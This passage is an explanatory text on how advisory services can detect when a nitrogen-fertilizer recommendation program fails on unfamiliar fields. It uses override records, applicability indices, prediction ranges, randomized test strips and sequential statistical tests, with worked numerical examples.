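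An unexplained override is weak evidence that the program is wrong. Suppose a program is badly wrong on 10 fields out of 100. Farmers override it on 6 of those fields, and on 27 of the other 90 because of habit, cost or what the shop had in stock. Only 6 of the 33 overrides, or 18%, then point to a bad recommendation. Now suppose that in 4 of the 33 overrides the farmer explains that they spread manure, which was not among the program's inputs, and that the program was badly wrong in 3 of those 4 cases. An override with that reason then has a 75% chance of identifying a real error. Several such overrides on similar farms can also warn of a problem with the program.

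Recording the reasons for overrides is old advice in business forecasting. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, recommends that organizations limit adjustments, make managers justify them in writing and assess the results. Limits make less sense on farms, where the person overriding the program owns the crop and bears the loss. A written reason is still useful, provided it takes only a few seconds to give. "Could not afford it", "not in stock" and "wanted to be safe" should be separate options from "the program is missing something", because only the last means that the farmer doubts the program's estimate.

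*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, recommends recording the algorithm's original output and how the adviser used it. A farm service that stored only the rate applied could not later tell whether the farmer had followed or overridden the recommendation.

The service must also find out what would have happened without the override. A farmer who cuts the rate by 40 pounds and gets a good harvest may still have made less money than the recommended rate would have earned. A test strip at the recommended rate can show whether that happened. One strip in one season is noisy, so the service should pool the results from many farmers who gave the same reason. If farmers who cite manure as their reason usually do better than the recommendation, the developer can add manure to the program's inputs, and those farmers will no longer need to override it.

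## How can silent failure be detected?

Before the season, a developer can check whether a field looks like the fields in the trials. That check misses a field that looks familiar but responds differently. To detect this failure, someone has to try more than one rate in that field and compare the harvests.

### Why a wrong rate leaves no trace

A farmer who applies one rate to a field never learns what yield another rate would have produced. Similarly, Xi, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* that nobody observes the true effect of a treatment on one patient. Developers therefore can't score individual recommendations against right answers, as they could with a program that labels photographs. They can only compare groups that received different treatments.

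Weather hides the loss as well. Suppose a program recommends 122 pounds of nitrogen an acre on the example field, where 180 is best. The crop yields 185 bushels an acre instead of 199. If weather typically moves the yield by 20 bushels from one year to the next, a loss of 14 looks like an ordinary poor season. A farmer who compared yields before and after adopting the program would need about 32 years of data from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. Better hybrids would also distort the comparison. At the Midwest's yield growth of 1.2% a year, this field would gain 14 bushels in about six years, enough to cancel out the loss.

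An advisory service that judged the program by yield could mistake too much nitrogen for a slight improvement on the best rate. At 245 pounds, the field yields 200 bushels, one more than at the best rate, but the farmer loses $27.50 an acre.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a field is

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to decide where a model's tested accuracy should hold. They calculate a *dissimilarity index* for each new place and compare it with a threshold. For a fertilizer program, the steps are:

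1. Put all the measured features on one scale. For each feature, subtract the average of the training fields and divide by their standard deviation.
2. Multiply each feature by its importance in the model, so that a feature the model hardly uses has little influence.
3. Find the distance from the new field to the most similar training field.
4. Divide this by the average distance between pairs of training fields. The result is the index. It is 0 if the new field matches a training field exactly.
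5. Calculate the index for every training field too, using the nearest field outside its own cross-validation group. Discard outliers, and use the highest remaining value as the threshold. New fields that do not exceed it are in the model's area of applicability.

Suppose a model uses rainfall, with an importance of 2, and soil organic matter, with an importance of 1. Across the training fields, the standard deviation is 100 millimetres for rainfall and 1 percentage point for organic matter. A new field gets 550 millimetres of rain and has 2% organic matter. The most similar training field gets 700 millimetres and has 2.5%. The differences are 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations, or 3 and 0.5 when multiplied by importance, so the distance is √(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04. If pairs of training fields are 2.7 apart on average, the index is 3.04 ÷ 2.7 = 1.13. With a threshold of 0.6, the new field is well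 outside the area of applicability.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe with known true values. Inside the area of applicability, the models' errors were close to those in cross-validation, and outside it they were much larger. In one example, the typical error was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside, compared with 0.08 in cross-validation. The index was much less useful for ranking places inside the area by error. On average, the error it predicted for each place explained only 21% of the variation in the true errors.

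The threshold is also partly a convention. In an earlier version of the paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) set it at the 95th percentile of the training fields' values.

One weakness of the index is that a single odd training field can make a whole group of new fields look familiar. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many training points lie within the threshold distance. In two simulations, they used each measure to predict the average error among similar places. When the training points were scattered at random, the count explained 74% of the variation in that error and the index explained 57%. When the points were clustered, the figures were 71% and 40%. On a real map of plant species in South America, parts of the western Amazon had a low index, which suggests familiar conditions, but very few similar training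 points.

These simulations favoured both measures because the simulated outcome depended only on climate features that the models could use, which ruled out a response shift. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) describe free software for the method in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, and warn that the method's error estimates reflect only distances between measured features. In the example above, a field with 700 millimetres of rain and 2.5% organic matter scores 0, even if its soil lacks sulphur.

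Linnenbrink and colleagues note that when a model lacks an important feature, a distant region may resemble the training data on the other features even though different relationships apply there. Geographic distance can provide some warning in such cases. A recommendation could therefore state how far away the nearest trial was and how similar its field was to the farmer's.

### Ranges that fail in new conditions

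*Conformal prediction* turns a single recommended rate into a range. The developer sets aside some trials and records how far the model's rate was from the measured optimum in each. With 99 trials and a target of 90%, the range extends on both sides of the recommended rate by the 90th smallest error. If that error is 60 pounds, a recommendation of 150 becomes a range of 90 to 210. However poor the model is, the range has at least a 90% chance of containing a new field's optimum, provided that the new field and the trials are *exchangeable*. They are exchangeable if they are all random draws from the same population.

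A new region usually breaks that condition. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 ways of producing ranges meant to contain 95% of true values, using seven engineering datasets. In familiar conditions, the ranges from the conformal methods contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under the most severe shifts, the 11 methods that always gave a range captured only 40 to 75% on average, and none was consistently better than the others. Some ranges contained every true value, but only because they were twice as wide as the whole spread of values in the data. In the Corn Belt trials, where the optima ran from 0 to 315 kilograms a hectare, a range that wide would span 630 kilograms a hectare.

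The twelfth method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, and gives no range when too few do. Under the severe shifts, it gave no range 85% of the time. This avoids giving the farmer a false range, but the farmer still has to choose a rate.

The method is less reliable when the inputs look normal. One dataset came from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian street, and Lawal and colleagues trained the models on readings from before December and tested them on the following winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter values were outside the earlier range. But cold weather and the sensor's age had changed how its signal related to the actual carbon monoxide level. This is a response shift, and giving more weight to similar past readings cannot correct it.

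The width of a predicted range can also be a poor warning. *SteelAgent* (2026) describes a system that predicts the strength of steel and gives ranges that should contain 90% of the true values. In tests, the ranges contained 91% of the true values in the best case, but only 37.6% when all the data from one source were missing from training. The average width varied only from 357 to 412 megapascals, so an engineer could not have told from the width which ranges to trust.

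### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Another approach is to estimate a model's accuracy at a new site from its predictions there. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. If it is 80% confident on average, it should be right about 80% of the time.

Kolluru and colleagues compared this with a second signal when they tested a crop-mapping model at eight sites, using satellite images from inside and outside the growing season. For the second signal, they ran the model 20 times with random parts of its final stage switched off, then measured how widely the combined prediction was spread over the possible crops and land types. The table shows some of the results.

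| Site and images | Average confidence | Land classified correctly | Spread of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska, growing season | 85% | 84% | 0.48 |
| Kearney, outside it | 76% | 36% | 0.76 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil, growing season | 75% | 69% | 0.77 |
| Santa Maria, outside it | 62% | 43% | 1.09 |
| Dimmitt, Texas, growing season | 57% | 46% | 1.26 |

At Kearney, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy in the growing season but was a very poor guide to it outside that season. When given images from the wrong season, the model was wrong but at least 50% confident on 12 to 51% of the land across the eight sites.

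Kolluru and colleagues recommend the second signal, the spread, because it rose outside the growing season at all eight sites. But average confidence also fell at all eight. They tested whether confidence matched accuracy, but only whether the spread moved in the right direction, which is an easier test. A fixed alarm level for the spread would also work badly, because one low enough to catch the failed Kearney map would set off false alarms for the growing-season maps at six of the eight sites. The spread is therefore more useful for noticing a change at a familiar site than for judging a new one.

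No method that uses only a model's inputs and predictions can detect a pure response shift. Suppose two districts have identical soil test results, weather and satellite images, but only one lacks sulphur. Any calculation from those data gives the same result for both, so it raises an alarm in both districts or in neither. Unrecorded irrigation can create the same problem, as it probably did for the yield models that Chakravarty tested in the Prairie Gateway. To tell such places apart, someone has to measure the missing feature or compare harvests.

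### Randomized test strips

Test strips, which receive an alternative rate, provide the missing comparison. Their locations in the field should be random, set by a computer or a coin toss. Otherwise a farmer who doubts the program might put the alternative rate on the best land, or try it where a poor crop would matter least.

The number of plots needed at each rate is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)².

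Here σ is the typical variation between plots and δ is the difference the farmer wants to detect. 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The square of their sum is 7.84. If plots vary by 10% and the yield loss is 5%, the farmer needs 2 × 7.84 × (10/5)², or about 63 plots at each rate.

Few farmers would lay out 126 plots. Testing the two rates side by side reduces the number needed, because neighbouring plots have similar soil. If neighbours share half of the variation between plots, 32 pairs are enough.

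The calculation also depends on whether the farmer compares yields or profits. The table uses the example field, where plots vary by 20 bushels, and compares the program's rate with the best rate.

| Program's error | Change in yield (bu/acre) | Change in profit ($/acre) | Plots per rate to detect the yield change | Plots per rate to detect the profit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 lb too little | −14.2 | −42 | 32 | 89 |
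| 65 lb too much | +1 | −27.50 | 6,272 | 208 |

A farmer would find it practically impossible to detect excess fertilizer by comparing yields. Even if the farmer did detect a difference, the higher rate would appear better. The comparison should therefore subtract the cost of the fertilizer from the value of each yield.

Since nobody knows the best rate in advance, the farmer should try strips above and below the recommended rate. A single strip with plenty of nitrogen, like those some crop sensors require, can reveal a shortage but not an excess. Even with many plots, one season's trial shows only which rate was better in that season's weather.

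### Combining farms without hiding a bad district

An advisory service can get enough plots by combining many farms, but the average can then hide a local failure. Suppose ten districts each have 20 plots at the program's rate and 20 at an alternative rate. In nine districts the two rates do equally well, and in the tenth the program's rate loses 12% of the yield. The average loss across all ten is 1.2%, with a standard error of 1%, so the loss will probably not be statistically significant in the combined data. In the tenth district alone, the expected result is a 12% loss with a standard error of 3.2%, which is very strong evidence of a real loss.

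If the program is fine everywhere, testing ten districts separately at the 5% level still gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. For claims that need firm support, Xi and colleagues recommend controlling the chance of any false finding across the whole set of tests. A simple way to do this is to divide the 5% by ten and test each district at the 0.5% level. An alarm would then require a measured loss of about 9%, which the bad district would usually exceed.

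A *hierarchical model* analyses all the districts together but gives each its own estimate, using partial pooling. In the example, the true losses have a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points across districts, so each district's own result gets a weight of 0.56. If the bad district's measured loss is 12%, the model's estimate is 7.3%, with a typical error of 2.4 points. This estimate understates the loss but still stands out clearly. With only five plots at each rate, the estimate would be 3.8% with a typical error of 3.1 points, and the service would probably miss the failure. A hierarchical model makes better use of scarce data, but every district still needs a reasonable number of strips.

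The service also has to decide when to look at the results. Repeating an ordinary 5% test on the growing data after each of five harvests raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, each harvest adds to a running score:

score for the season = (δ/s²) × (measured loss − δ/2).

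Here δ is the loss the service wants to detect and s is the standard error of one season's result. For a 5% loss and a district with 20 plots at each rate, s² is 10, so each season's score is the measured percentage loss minus 2.5, divided by 2. To keep false alarms near 5% and missed failures near 20%, the service raises an alarm when the total score passes 2.77 and stops the test if it falls below −1.56. Measured losses of 6%, 3% and 7% would bring the total to 1.75, 2.0 and 4.25, so the alarm would come after the third harvest.

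A farm that tests alone would take much longer to detect a loss. With two plots at each rate, a real 5% loss adds 0.125 to the score in an average season, so the score takes about 22 years to reach 2.77. Detection also takes longer if the loss varies with the weather, because s must then include that variation.

If trials use several rates, researchers can estimate each field's optimum, and the service can also check how often its ranges contain that optimum. *SteelAgent* proposes a similar running check once measured outcomes arrive, but gives no false-alarm rate for it. Suppose a program's ranges should contain 90% of the optima, but in a new district they contain only 12 out of 20. If the ranges were sound, the chance of 12 or fewer would be about 1 in 2,400. This would show that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was the soil, the weather or the model.

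### Clusters of overrides

A cluster of farmers' overrides can be an early warning, because overrides take almost no effort to collect and are available months before the harvest. Suppose farmers normally override 20% of recommendations, but in one district they override 24 out of 60. The expected number is 12, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so 24 is nearly four standard deviations above it.

That calculation assumes the farmers decide independently, but neighbours often do not. If they discuss their decisions in groups of ten, and decisions within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation rises to 6.0 and the excess is only two standard deviations. In a service that watches a hundred districts, one or more would often reach that level by chance. A dealer who runs out of a product, a jump in the price of nitrogen or one sceptical adviser could also produce a cluster even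 when the program's advice is good.

A program that recommends too much nitrogen is more dangerous than one that recommends too little, because many farmers like to apply extra as insurance and may not object. For the same reason, a cluster of farmers who cut the recommended rate is probably a better warning than a cluster who raise it, provided those who cut it could afford the full amount. Farmers who trust the program completely will not override it even when it is wrong.

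The service could use clusters of overrides to decide where to put some of its test strips. It should place the rest at random, including in districts with no overrides, because otherwise it would never look for the failures that farmers don't notice.

### What to do after an alarm

The service should decide before the season how to respond to each alarm, because a farmer with a full spreader needs a rate that day. Kolluru and colleagues give this kind of guidance for the crop-mapping model, advising against relying on it outside the growing season or for minor crops in unfamiliar regions.

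One response is to keep the recommendation but widen its range. This is quick and discloses the uncertainty, but it can increase pollution because farmers profit from applying more when the estimate is less certain. On the example field, the most profitable amount to add to the estimate is about 20 pounds when the typical error is 50 pounds, and about 48 pounds when the error grows to 80.

The service could instead return to the regional rate, which is reasonable if trials in the area support it, but often they do not. A field may be outside the program's area of applicability because nobody has run trials on similar land, so the regional rate has no evidence from such land either. If a check rejects most fields in a new region, as Lawal and colleagues' most cautious method did with most cases, most farmers there will receive the regional rate, and it will need testing as much as the program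 did.

Suppose the best nitrogen rates in a new region average 200 pounds with a standard deviation of 40, but the regional rate is 140 because it comes from trials elsewhere. On fields like the example field, the regional rate is usually too low and loses an average of $65 an acre. A program with a typical error of 80 pounds loses less, about $54, if it errs equally often in both directions, because too much nitrogen costs less than too little. Falling back to the regional rate would therefore cost farmers about $11 an acre.

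Local trials could do much better than either. If the service runs ten trials and each measures its field's optimum with a typical error of 60 pounds, using the average result as the new regional rate reduces the loss to about $20 an acre. If all ten take place in one season and the weather shifts the average optimum by 27.5 pounds, as in Iowa, the loss is about $26. Even then, the loss on 10,000 acres is about $390,000 a year less than with the old regional rate.

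Schumacher and colleagues' count of similar training points can show which kinds of fields most need these trials. Until the results arrive, farmers will have to use the regional rate or the program's rate. The service should tell them how many of the trials used to set that rate took place on land like theirs, even if none did.
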